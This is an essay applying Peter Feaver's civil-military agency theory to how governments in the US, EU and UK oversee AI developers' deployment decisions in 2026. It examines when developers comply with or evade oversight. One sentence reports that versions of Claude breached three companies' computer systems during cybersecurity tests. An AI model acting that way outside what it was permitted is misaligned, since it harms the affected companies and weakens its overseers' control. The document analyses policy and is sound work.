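# How Civilian Governments Control Private AI Developers' Deployment Decisions

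## Who oversees AI developers, and which decisions are at stake

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models outside China. These developers decide who may use a model, when, and with which safeguards against misuse. Governments increasingly want influence over these deployment decisions, and in 2026 they began to gain it. The US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, gained the power to have a model taken off the market.

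In the study of armed forces, civilian control means an elected government's authority over its generals. Armies and AI developers both know far more about their own work than the officials who supervise them. The political scientist Peter Feaver analysed the military case with the principal-agent model from economics, which is a natural starting point for analysing AI developers too.

### The principal-agent problem

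A driver takes a car with squealing brakes to a garage. The mechanic inspects them and says the pads need replacing. The driver cannot tell whether this is true but agrees to the work, and afterward cannot tell whether the mechanic fitted new pads or cleaned the old ones. This matters because the mechanic's interests differ from the driver's. The garage earns more from a replacement than from a cleaning, and more still from charging for a replacement it never does.

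Economists call the driver the principal, the party that delegates a task or sets limits, and the mechanic the agent, whose conduct the principal tries to control. Not knowing the state of the brakes is a problem of hidden information, and not knowing what the mechanic did in the workshop is a problem of hidden action. Economists separate the two because the remedies differ. A second opinion before the work starts settles whether the pads are worn, but it doesn't ensure that the mechanic fits new ones. For that, the driver has to watch, inspect the work afterwards, or insist on a guarantee that makes bad work expensive for the garage.

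With AI, the principal is a government body and the agent is the company. (The industry also uses "agent" for software that carries out tasks on its own.) The hidden information is about the model, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in banking software or how easily a user can get past its safeguards with prompts. The company has months of training records and test results, but officials see only what the company gives them. The hidden action is the company's conduct. Officials cannot see whether staff ran the tests they described, how the company uses the model on its own premises, or whether it relaxed a safeguard after release without saying so.

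Unlike a mechanic who has checked the brakes, an AI developer often does not know everything its own model can do. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. An overseer with good testers can therefore learn things about a model that its developer missed, although the developer usually still decides whether the testers get access.

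The comparison also leaves out harm to third parties. The driver chose the garage, pays it, and rides in the car afterwards, but no government hired OpenAI to build a model. OpenAI's shareholders and customers are in the driver's position, and if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients are probably neither. Rasmusen (2004), writing on the law of agency, treats harm to third parties as the typical legal problem, as when an agent wrecks a school bus that the principal is not riding in. Such harm gives a government reason to step in as a principal over a company it never hired. Since the government has no contract to enforce, its authority has to come from law or from the company's consent.

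### The decisions in dispute

The first decision an overseer might want to change is how a company uses a new model internally, before any customer has seen it. Staff use new models for research and programming, and harm can start there. International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that versions of Anthropic's Claude breached three companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in British safeguards.

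Next, a developer may release the model to selected partners, such as security firms that can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Which partners should get access is disputed. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, the most capable ones, and AISI had resumed testing them by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

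Public release opens the model to anyone with an account, through an app or through an interface that other firms build into their software. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch how people use it, close accounts and, if necessary, switch the model off. An overseer who reconsiders after release can still order the developer to take these steps.

That is no longer true once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it, and remove its safeguards. No order to the developer can recall the copies, so the overseer's only real chance to act is before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists such irreversible releases as one of its ten gaps, and notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more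 open-weight models.

The last kind of decision is whether to change a model or its availability after release. A developer can loosen a filter, connect the model to new tools, or open a restricted version to more customers, and any of these may leave the public with something riskier than what officials examined. The Commons committee wants systems reassessed after material changes to their capabilities, safeguards or use, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A bill before the US Congress would require government review before first release and again after substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

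### The overseers and their powers

A civilian overseer is any elected or appointed non-military authority that supervises a developer, whether a legislature, president, ministry, regulator or court. As of December 2026, the European Union has the fullest set of binding powers over the most capable models, the United States has a patchwork of powers, and the United Kingdom relies mostly on developers' consent.

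In the United States, the technical expertise and the legal authority to oversee AI developers are in different places. The expertise is in a small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The office works through voluntary agreements. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, but in September President Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As Transformer pointed out in July, neither the companies nor other federal officials have any legal duty to listen to the office. Its staff now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

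Binding rules in the US come from the Commerce Department and the states. The Commerce Department can impose export controls, as it did on Mythos and Fable. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, which a federal bill would displace (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress has passed no equivalent. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but lawmakers have not settled which core ideas to include in a federal law (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

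In the EU, the European Commission oversees AI developers through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require developers to reduce risks, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists these powers and states that the Commission prefers to start with technical dialogue and use them where that falls short. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

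The UK's AISI is widely respected as a tester and has about eight times the funding of its US counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But AISI is not a regulator, and it sees models before release because developers let it. Britain's data protection, competition and communications regulators have binding powers over how businesses use AI in their respective fields, but none has a general power to stop a model's release. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the government had announced no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. The Commons committee wants a separate regulator able to delay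 or prohibit deployment. Even that regulator's reach would be limited, since most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain could presumably set conditions on what they sell to British customers, as the EU does, but it would find it much harder to govern what a Californian company does with a model in its own offices.

### Why companies usually want fewer restrictions

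The usual premise is that a developer would choose fewer restrictions than its overseer wants. This difference is called the preference gap. Without it, hidden information and hidden action would do little damage.

Much of the gap between what a developer and an overseer would choose comes from harm to other people. Suppose a month of extra testing would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but would cost the developer $50 million in lost profit. The month is worth $100 million to society in expected damage avoided, so an overseer who counts all the damage wants the delay. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, waiting saves it $10 million and costs it $50 million, so it releases. These figures are invented, and a fuller calculation would include what users lose by waiting, which might favour release. Still, the example shows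 that a developer can make this choice without being careless or acting in bad faith.

Competition makes waiting more expensive, because customers who move to a rival during that month may never come back, and the company then loses more than a month's profit. Some of this pressure seems to reach the staff who are supposed to raise concerns. The Society for Computers & Law reported that former employees told the Commons committee about commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage people from speaking up. People who have left a company and agreed to testify about it are not a random sample of its workforce, so their testimony is better evidence that the pressure exists than of how common it is.

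Judging by public statements alone, at least one AI developer wants more restriction than President Trump does. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation that included testing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US testing office more money and support, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", the idea behind a voluntary accord that he and six technology executives signed in September.

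Competition explains part of this. A developer that would lose heavily by waiting alone may lose little if every rival has to wait as well, so it can sincerely ask for a law while resisting a restriction that applies only to itself. Publicly supporting regulation also demands little of companies until a regulator enforces it, and the Associated Press found it unclear how much oversight they would accept in practice. The premise is probably most reliable when a company has a finished model and an official wants it to delay release. It is much less reliable for general rules that bind the whole industry.

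### Strictness, timing and who decides

Developers and overseers may disagree about how strict the rules should be, when a developer may release a model, or who makes the final decision. These disputes are easy to confuse, and a concession on one need not lead to concessions on the others.

How strict a safety standard is depends on which dangers it covers and how much risk it allows. Developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The British government has not defined the harms and risk levels it would accept, which is the first gap on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list. Until it does, nobody can tell how far its standards differ from the developers'.

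A government and a developer can agree that a model should be released but disagree about when. The US administration eventually approved GPT-5.6, so the effect on OpenAI was a delay. Delay hurts a company that is racing competitors, but an overseer's testers need time above all to find problems.

People can agree on everything else and still disagree about who decides. The California congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates in the United States both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Yet lawmakers remain split over whether federal rules should override state rules. Companies and the government can also disagree about who decides. A developer that tests thoroughly, shares its results and holds a model back for a month has conceded a lot on strictness and timing but has given up no authority. Its continued authority becomes apparent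 only when officials judge a model unsafe and the company disagrees after seeing the same results.

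## The civil-military agency model and how it maps onto a company

A developer who disagrees with officials about a test result is in much the same position as a general who reads the same intelligence as the president and reaches a different conclusion. In a democracy the general has a duty to carry out the president's decision anyway, and usually does. Scholars of civil-military relations try to explain why. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) describes the field's basic problem as how to have a military strong enough to do what civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only that.

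Much of this literature is about preventing coups, which is of little use for thinking about software companies. Feaver's later work is about everyday control over budgets, strategy and the use of force, where officers get their way through expertise and prestige, which AI developers also have.

### Huntington's two forms of control

For half a century the most influential account of civilian control was *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Under what Huntington called objective control, civilians make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy but leave officers to run military affairs. In return, the officers stay out of politics and obey whichever group legitimately holds power. This bargain depends on professionalism, which means that officers acquire a specialised skill over a long career, answer to society for how they use it, and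 belong to a corps whose standards include obeying civilian orders.

Under subjective control, civilians restrict the military's autonomy through laws and close supervision, or draw officers towards civilian values so that both groups want the same things. Huntington thought this dangerous because it pulls officers into politics and makes them worse at fighting. Many officers agreed. Owens (2003) reports in *Civilian Rumsfeld* that the military came to believe without question that civilian meddling lost the Vietnam War.

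Huntington's account is circular. If a professional officer is by definition one who obeys civilians, professionalism cannot explain why officers obey. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's ideas suit African democracies, points out this problem and suggests that officers may obey in exchange for near-complete freedom in their own field. On that reading, Huntington was already describing an exchange between parties with different interests, which is how Feaver sees civil-military relations.

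The Cold War also counted against the theory. Huntington believed that a liberal society could not sustain the forces it needed against the Soviet Union, and that Americans would have to become more conservative. Instead, *Agency Theory* recounts, the Cold War years brought the civil rights movement, a larger welfare state and wider individual rights. Civilians also intruded into military affairs throughout, according to Owens, who draws on Feaver, so the United States prevailed without much objective control.

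Objective control of AI would mean that officials set the goals and trust a company's engineers to decide how to meet them. But the engineers have no equivalent of the officer corps. They need no licence, no professional body can expel them from the field, and their employer decides whom to promote. A company may have strong internal standards, but it can rewrite them. Subjective control would mean detailed legal limits on the company's choices, or managers who want what officials want.

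### Feaver's game, step by step

*Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats obedience as a choice that officers make after considering whether civilians will catch and punish them. Officers "work" when they diligently carry out what civilians want, and "shirk" when they substitute their own preference. An officer can therefore shirk while putting in eighteen-hour days. *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (Sulmasy and Yoo, 2007) lists some ways officers can shirk, including leaking information to derail a policy, stalling on an order, and inflating their estimates of the troops, casualties and time an operation would need.

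In Feaver's account, officers want more than the usual agent in economics, who only wants to be paid while working less. Officers have preferences about policy, and they also want honour and autonomy. They don't want to risk their lives needlessly, and when they do fight they want overwhelming superiority.

Civilians move first, by choosing how closely to monitor the military. They can rely on the military's own reports and on alarms raised by outsiders, such as journalists and think tanks. Or they can monitor intrusively, with regular audits, inspections and mandatory reports. This takes up civilians' time and can interfere with the operation. The military then decides whether to work or shirk. Civilians may not detect shirking, but if they do, they must decide whether to punish it.

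Feaver thought that earlier principal-agent models had neglected the decision whether to punish by assuming that punishment was automatic. A president who dismisses a famous general may face a backlash in Congress and the newspapers, and so may prefer to do nothing. Officers know this and act on what they expect civilians to do later, so one solves the game by reasoning backwards from the end.

The military works as long as:

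**gain from shirking < chance of detection × chance of punishment × cost of punishment**

The gain is how much more the officers value getting their own way than following orders, so it grows with the preference gap. The chance of punishment is the chance that civilians punish shirking once they have detected it. The three factors on the right make up the expected penalty.

Suppose officers gain 10 from shirking, lose 30 if punished, and expect civilians to punish half of the cases they detect. If civilians rely on reports and detect one case in five, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3, which is less than 10, so the military shirks. If civilians monitor closely and detect four cases in five, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 30 = 12, and the military works. Now suppose civilians lose political strength, and officers expect them to punish only 30% of the cases they detect. With the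 same close monitoring, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.3 × 30 = 7.2, and the military shirks even though civilians would detect most shirking.

Because the factors multiply, more of one cannot always make up for too little of another. When the chance of punishment is 0.3, even perfect detection yields an expected penalty of only 9, still less than the gain from disobeying, so adding inspectors cannot produce obedience. Civilians would have to punish more reliably, raise the penalty itself above about 42, or narrow the preference gap until the gain fell below 7.2.

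Civilians decide how closely to monitor by similar arithmetic. If obedience is worth 20 to them, close monitoring costs 5, and the chance of punishment is 0.5, then close monitoring is well worth its cost because it turns shirking into working. But if the gain from shirking were only 2, the military would work under loose monitoring too, since 2 is less than 3, and close monitoring would cost the civilians 5 without changing the military's behavior. Huntington's objective control is then a special case, in which civilians leave officers alone because both want nearly the same things.

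When the chance of punishment is 0.3, close monitoring does not produce obedience, and civilians who cared only about deterrence would stop doing it. Civilians might still monitor closely because an official who notices a delay early can sometimes reverse it, and because monitoring may now take few resources.

Civilians can also punish officers with more monitoring, which officers dislike, or reward good conduct by promising less. Better monitoring may change what the two sides argue about, since officers who can no longer hide departures from a plan have more reason to influence the plan itself. Coletta and Feaver proposed in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (2006) that as officers saw their autonomy disappearing, they would do more tacit bargaining with the president over how many resources to commit to a crisis.

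### The Cold War and the 1990s

Feaver concluded that during the Cold War civilians monitored intrusively and the military worked. According to Owens, the two sides wanted very different things, but intrusive monitoring was fairly easy and officers thought punishment likely. Feaver gives great weight to President Harry Truman's dismissal of Douglas MacArthur in 1951. Truman was unpopular, and MacArthur was a popular war hero who had publicly opposed the decision to fight a limited war in Korea. Officers who had seen Truman accept the political damage of firing MacArthur had reason to think that a later president would fire them too.

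Feaver found that civilians still monitored the military intrusively in the 1990s, but the military shirked. Their preferences had moved further apart, so the military had more to gain from shirking. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, powerful. Colin Powell, a popular general with good political instincts, held the post. President Bill Clinton had an uneasy relationship with the armed forces and was in a poor position to punish shirking.

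Sulmasy and Yoo describe the shirking. When Clinton moved to lift the ban on openly gay service members, the Joint Chiefs objected at once, the military lobbied Congress, and threats of mass resignations leaked to the press. Within a few months Clinton had retreated to the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" compromise. The military shirked even though civilians were well informed. Officials in Washington received more real-time reports on operations than ever before, and civilians picked bombing targets during the Kosovo campaign. Owens reports Feaver's finding that civilians monitored intrusively, but soon afterward writes that there was "practically no civilian oversight" in the Clinton years. Both statements can be true only if oversight requires more than monitoring.

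Sulmasy and Yoo also cite Powell's public opposition to intervention in Bosnia, which he set out in a *New York Times* interview and then in an article. The article appeared in October 1992, before Clinton's election, so Clinton's weakness cannot explain it.

The larger difficulty is that officers leave no record of how likely they thought punishment was. Anyone applying the model has to infer this likelihood from the politics of the time, already knowing whether the officers obeyed. The political scientist Michael Desch offered a rival explanation, arguing that civilian control is weakest when a country faces little outside threat. His theory would also predict good order in the Cold War and trouble after it, so comparing two periods in one country cannot distinguish the theories. Nielsen's *Civil–Military Relations Theory and Military Effectiveness* points out that scholars did not even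 agree on how serious the trouble was.

The inequality also takes the chance of punishment as given, so it doesn't explain why civilians punish in some cases and not in others. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) addresses this question by examining MacArthur's insubordination under Truman and Powell's part in blocking Clinton's plan. Overseers of AI developers need an answer too, because a legal power to fine companies deters them little if they expect officials never to use it.

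### The right to be wrong

The model describes when officers obey, but Feaver also thinks they nearly always should. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," he wrote in a passage that *Agency Theory* quotes. Officers may know far more about war, but that does not entitle them to authority the civilians have not given them, because voters choose the civilians and can remove them. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a chain of delegation in which the public gives authority to the government, and the government gives some of it to the military.

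Feaver still wants officers to argue, strenuously if necessary, and then to carry out the decision faithfully. In his view, even "foolish working" serves the republic better than "enlightened shirking". The rule also has a practical justification, apart from the democratic one, because officers have information that civilians lack. If officers could override civilians whenever they were sure they knew better, civilians could not tell an officer who did know better from one who merely wanted a bigger budget.

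The sociologist James Burk disputed the strict version of this view in a 2009 essay on responsible obedience. He argued that society holds officers morally responsible for what they do, and that nobody can be responsible without some freedom to act. A profession therefore needs some protected discretion, even though officers will sometimes use it to do things that are wrong or unauthorised. *Dissent, Resignation, and the Moral Agency of Senior Military Professionals* (2016) also argues that senior officers always retain the moral agency to dissent. Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* goes further, arguing that officers may have to resist even lawful orders in extraordinary circumstances, because civilian leaders can themselves threaten civil society and the military's neutrality.

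Those who defend obedience reply mostly on practical grounds. Feaver (2017) argued in *Resign in Protest?* that officers who fear a bad decision already have ample recourse because they can advise against it within the chain of command. He added that if civilians reject the advice, the country is very unlikely to gain from a crisis that senior officers provoke to publicize their disagreement. Feaver's *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) discusses a related argument by another scholar, Golby, who could not find plausible real cases that met the published criteria for a justified resignation. Golby also feared that encouraging resignation would destroy the trust that candid advice depends on.

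These replies are persuasive against making protest resignations a habit, but much weaker against Lawfare's argument about rare emergencies in which the civilians are the danger. In those emergencies, advice within the chain of command doesn't help because the person at the top is the problem.

Burk's objection also applies to the model itself. If officers obey out of duty, a calculation about getting caught may leave out their main reason for obeying. Feaver responds by counting honour among the things that officers want. In the earlier example, suppose that disobeying would trouble an officer's conscience enough to reduce the gain from 10 to 6. The expected penalty of 7.2 now exceeds the gain, so the officer obeys even under a president who rarely punishes. This change is reasonable, but unless someone can measure honour separately, a defender of the model can explain any surprising act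 of obedience by assuming that the officer values honour more.

Feaver has since given norms more importance. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judges that the 1996 analysis was "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". Accepting that civilians may be wrong strains military professionalism, and Feaver now urges scholars to concentrate on the norms that build trust between civilians and the military. But an overseer of an AI developer cannot count on a long tradition of obedience to make up for weak penalties.

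Another criticism is that officers do not always either work or shirk. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On Obedience* (2020) credits the philosopher Shanks Kaurin with showing that obedience runs along a continuum of intention and action. An officer might carry out an order promptly but without enthusiasm, or carry out most of it. The model can account for some of this if the inequality is applied to each act separately. An officer gains little by skipping one report but is unlikely to be caught, while open refusal brings a large gain but is certain to be detected. The same officer can then sensibly obey the order and be late with the report. This calculation still leaves out intention, which matters when civilians decide whether to trust someone again.

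Orders can also be vague, and someone who interprets a vague order through the habits of their own organisation may depart from what civilians wanted without meaning to defy them. A clearer order might help with this, but a larger penalty does little. *Principled Agents* (2017) proposes amending agency theory to account for the separate cultures of the American armed services. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians* welcomes a book by Donnithorne that pursues the same idea and criticises Feaver's framework.

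### Translating the terms

The table shows what Feaver's terms mean for a developer. Its right-hand column applies where the overseer has a legal power or an agreement covering the conduct in question.

| Term | Armed forces | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Carrying out orders fully and competently | Running the required tests, keeping agreed safeguards, reporting fully and on time, holding a model back when the overseer requires it |
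| Shirking | Delays, leaks, inflated estimates, open disobedience | Early release, weaker safeguards, late or partial reports |
| Legitimate advice | Candid argument with civilians before they decide | Disputing a test result or a proposed limit, with the evidence, before the overseer decides |
| Gain from shirking | A preferred policy, more autonomy | Earlier revenue, lower costs, control of the timetable |
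| Monitoring | Reports, hearings, audits, press scrutiny | Reports, inspections, independent tests, staff who raise concerns |
| Punishment | Dismissal, demotion, budget cuts, military courts | Mainly fines and restrictions on selling the model |

The preference gap often runs in opposite directions for generals and AI developers. Over Bosnia and Haiti, generals were reluctant to do what some civilians wanted, and they shirked largely by raising difficulties. A developer with a finished model usually wants to deploy it sooner than an official would like, so it tends to shirk by going ahead or by skipping a precaution.

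Officials can detect some kinds of disobedience more easily than others. Everyone can see a public release, so officials will almost certainly detect an early one, and the developer's obedience depends on whether they would punish it and how severely. Officials are much less likely to notice if staff quietly relax a safeguard after release or a report leaves out a bad result.

In the previous section's invented example, skipping the month of extra testing left the company $40 million better off. Suppose the overseer has ordered the tests and punishes half the violations it detects. If the company openly releases a month early, a penalty above $80 million is enough to deter it. If the company instead cuts the tests short and reports that it completed them, and the overseer detects one such case in five, the penalty has to exceed $400 million, five times as much, even though the company's gain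 is the same.

If cooperation is voluntary, a company faces no legal penalty for withdrawing. Detection doesn't create legal deterrence without a penalty, so even excellent testers, such as those at Britain's AISI, add none by themselves. They can still change a company's mind by showing it a flaw that it missed. A company may also cooperate because it worries about its reputation or believes in the testing.

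### Hard cases

Working requires more than following the letter of an instruction. According to *Agency Theory*, Feaver's list of what civilians want includes a military that does what they asked, makes a full effort and is reasonably competent. The competence criterion is useful for AI because a developer can run every required test in good faith and still overlook a dangerous ability in its model. The developer has still worked if careful testers elsewhere would also have overlooked it, but not if it gave the job to two people for an afternoon.

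Feaver's list also covers control over decisions. Civilians want to make the key decisions themselves, choose which ones to leave to the military, and keep their authority from being undermined over time. An agent can fail on these points while obeying every order. Feaver's example, described by Sulmasy and Yoo, is the American military's decision after Vietnam to rely more heavily on reserves. Nobody disobeyed, but the change limited later presidents' options by making it hard to fight abroad without calling up reservists, which was thought to require broad public support first.

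A developer could have a similar effect by building a new model into hospitals, banks and government offices before officials finish examining it. The overseer would still have the formal power to order a withdrawal, but using it would disrupt hospitals. Whether this counts as shirking depends on the developer's purpose. Rapid adoption alone doesn't show an intention to constrain officials, because companies want customers quickly for ordinary commercial reasons. The overseer is constrained either way, which is a reason to decide on limits before wide adoption.

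Advice is hard to classify because a developer, like an army, is both the expert and an interested party. Sulmasy and Yoo suggest that an agent who sways a decision through real expertise may not be shirking, whereas one who manipulates information to get the result probably is. For example, a company might tell a regulator that another month of testing would let a foreign competitor overtake it. If the company honestly believes this and shares its supporting analysis, it is giving advice, even though it would profit from a shorter test. If its own staff had concluded that the competitor was a year behind and the company withheld their analysis, it has shirked, even if the regulator freely agreed to shorten the test, because the company shaped what the regulator knew.

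Public dissent is harder still to map onto a company. The U.S. Army's *Breaking Ranks* describes a traditional view that officers may dissent only in the most exceptional circumstances, and only about the purely military aspects of a decision. By that standard, Powell's newspaper article on Bosnia was at best questionable. A company that publishes an article against a proposed AI law is taking part in politics as any business may, provided it obeys the law once it is in force. If the military standard applied to companies, most lobbying would count as shirking, and the term would no longer be useful.

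A developer that holds back a model officials would allow is not usually shirking. A general who refuses an order to attack has disobeyed, but the developer has only been permitted to sell its model, not ordered to. Holding the model back would be shirking if a contract or law required the developer to supply it, because the developer would then be putting its own preference ahead of its customer's wishes or the law.

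Many AI disputes arise before Feaver's model can apply, because the overseer, like the British government so far, has not said what it wants. Without a stated standard, a company can still mislead officials or make later control harder, but it is not shirking when it releases a model that some of them privately dislike. If a developer is told only to "reduce serious risks" and interprets the phrase through its own engineering habits, officials cannot easily tell an honest misreading from evasion. To use Feaver's model, an overseer must first issue an instruction specific enough that officials can tell whether a company has disobeyed it.

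The right to be wrong is also narrower when a government regulates a company. An elected government can order a general to fight an unwise war, within the law, and the general has no private interest that outweighs the order. A regulator has only the powers that legislation gives it, and the company's owners have their own interests and rights. Within those powers, the regulator may still be wrong. If the law lets an official delay a model for a month on reasonable suspicion, and the suspicion later proves groundless, the company still had to wait. A company that believes the official has exceeded the law can openly challenge the decision without shirking.

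Feaver limited the theory to settings where the military sees itself as the civilians' agent and accepts their right to punish it. *Agency Theory* argues instead that the strategic game exists wherever there is a real civilian government and a separate military. Where officers lack such norms, it suggests, a government can draw on outside support, as when the Southern African Development Community, a regional organisation, intervened in Lesotho in 1998 after a suspected coup. It concedes that the African Union's measures against Mauritania after a coup in 2005 did not reverse it.

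Developers fall somewhere between Feaver's officers and a military that plots coups. They generally accept that governments may make laws and courts may enforce them, but many do not regard themselves as any government's agent, and they may dispute a particular penalty or an agency's authority to impose it. The inequality still applies to them because it requires only that a company weigh gains against penalties. But an overseer cannot assume that a company will accept punishment as willingly as American officers do in Feaver's account, and so must rely more on detection and penalties, or on narrowing the preference gap.

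## What a company can do that an army cannot

When Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, the general could not challenge the decision in court. A year later, with the Korean War still going on, Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that the president had no authority to seize the mills. An AI developer, like the steel companies and unlike MacArthur, does not work for the government, so it can challenge a government order in court.

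### The government's powers compared

A government can use the punishments Feaver describes, from tighter monitoring to dismissal and court martial, because the armed forces belong to it. It has only rough equivalents for companies.

| Power over the armed forces | Nearest equivalent over a developer | What the government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and promoting officers | A licence with conditions on the company or its managers | The choice of who is in charge |
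| Setting the budget | A government contract | Control over most of the income |
| Command | A statute, and orders issued under it | The ability to require almost anything lawful at short notice |
| Military justice | An injunction, backed by fines | Speed, and a direct threat to the individuals who disobey |
| Reorganising or abolishing units | Nationalisation or a forced break-up | A cheap procedure, and a hold on the staff |

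Civilians' power to appoint generals influences officers long before any dispute. In the United States, the president nominates generals and the Senate confirms them, so an ambitious colonel has years to learn what civilians want. A company's chief executive is chosen by its board. Governments that want a say in such choices usually require a licence. British financial regulators, for instance, must approve a bank's senior managers before they start work. But this only lets officials reject an unsuitable candidate. They cannot pass over a capable executive for one who cares more about safety, so they lose one way of narrowing the preference gap. Britain, the United States and the EU lack even this weaker power over the people who run AI developers.

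Congress pays for the whole army, and the Constitution forbids it to commit the money for more than two years at a time. A developer gets its money from customers and investors, and the government is one customer among many. Officials can offer a contract, attach conditions to it and threaten to cancel it, but their leverage depends on how much of the company's income comes from the government.

An officer can order a soldier to do almost anything lawful, even in situations nobody foresaw, but a regulator can order only what a statute allows, so legislators have to anticipate the situation. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model because the AI Act lists that power. In the United States, the closest thing to command is probably the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make firms accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. CEPA, a think tank, also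 points to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government can compel telecom firms to help it target foreigners abroad. Both statutes are much narrower than a general's authority. CEPA notes that Chinese law requires companies to support the state's objectives.

A soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits a crime, and a military court can impose a prison sentence. American military law also makes it an offence for an officer to use contemptuous words about the president. To control a company, the government can ask a civilian judge for an injunction ordering it to do something or to stop, and anyone who defies the injunction risks punishment for contempt. But the government has to persuade the judge first, while the company's lawyers argue against it. If the government wins a fine instead, the money comes from the shareholders, and the manager who made the decision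 may lose nothing.

Congress reorganised the armed forces through the Goldwater-Nichols Act, and the services had to accept it. To reorganise an unwilling company, a government can bring an antitrust case, which takes years, or nationalise it. In the United States, nationalisation would normally need an act of Congress. The Fifth Amendment also requires fair compensation, which for a leading AI developer would be hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would then own the computers and the model weights, but the researchers could resign the same week, whereas soldiers who leave without permission are deserters.

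### Owners, rights and courts

A company's board can replace a chief executive who gives up too much profit to please officials, whereas a general who loses an argument with the president has no other superior to satisfy.

Owners do not always push a company to resist government oversight. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, bars directors from knowingly having a company break the law for profit. Some companies also choose a legal form that gives directors more room to consider people other than shareholders. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But the company writes that purpose itself, and government officials may not share it.

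Companies also have rights against the government that officers hold only in a much weaker form. The First Amendment protects a company that campaigns against a policy, and the Fifth entitles it to fair procedure before the government takes away certain benefits. Courts weigh government employees' speech rights against the employer's need to run an effective service, and they treat contractors similarly when the government acts as a customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) limits this approach to cases where officials end or refuse a contract, and does not extend it to those where they use the state's wider powers to punish a company. The order relies on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that officials escape the First Amendment by targeting an organisation's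 business relationships instead of its words.

A company can challenge penalties in court, so they must be larger to deter it. In the earlier example, a penalty above $80 million was enough to deter an open release a month early. If courts overturn half of all penalties, the penalty has to exceed $160 million to have the same effect. Officials who expect to lose in court may also punish less often, which would raise the required penalty further. This isn't always a loss to the public, because some of the penalties that courts overturn will be ones that officials had no right to impose.

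### Lessons from military contractors

Private military contractors fall somewhere between an army and an AI developer. They do some of the same work as soldiers, such as guarding convoys and training troops, but they work for a fee and answer to owners.

Deborah Avant, in *The Market for Force* (2005), distinguishes between how effective armed force is, who decides how to use it, and whether its use fits society's values. Hiring contractors may make a government's force more effective but also change who decides how to use it. Avant argues that in the United States, contracting shifted decisions towards the executive, because Congress usually knows less about a contract than about a deployment of troops.

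Avant also studied how states license firms that sell military services abroad. American firms need a licence from the State Department. When one of them, MPRI, applied to work for the government of Equatorial Guinea in the late 1990s, officials refused because of that government's human rights record. The company kept lobbying, and the department eventually approved the licence. South Africa passed a stricter law in 1998. The country's best-known firm, Executive Outcomes, closed, but people with the same skills went on working from other countries, where the South African government had less influence over them.

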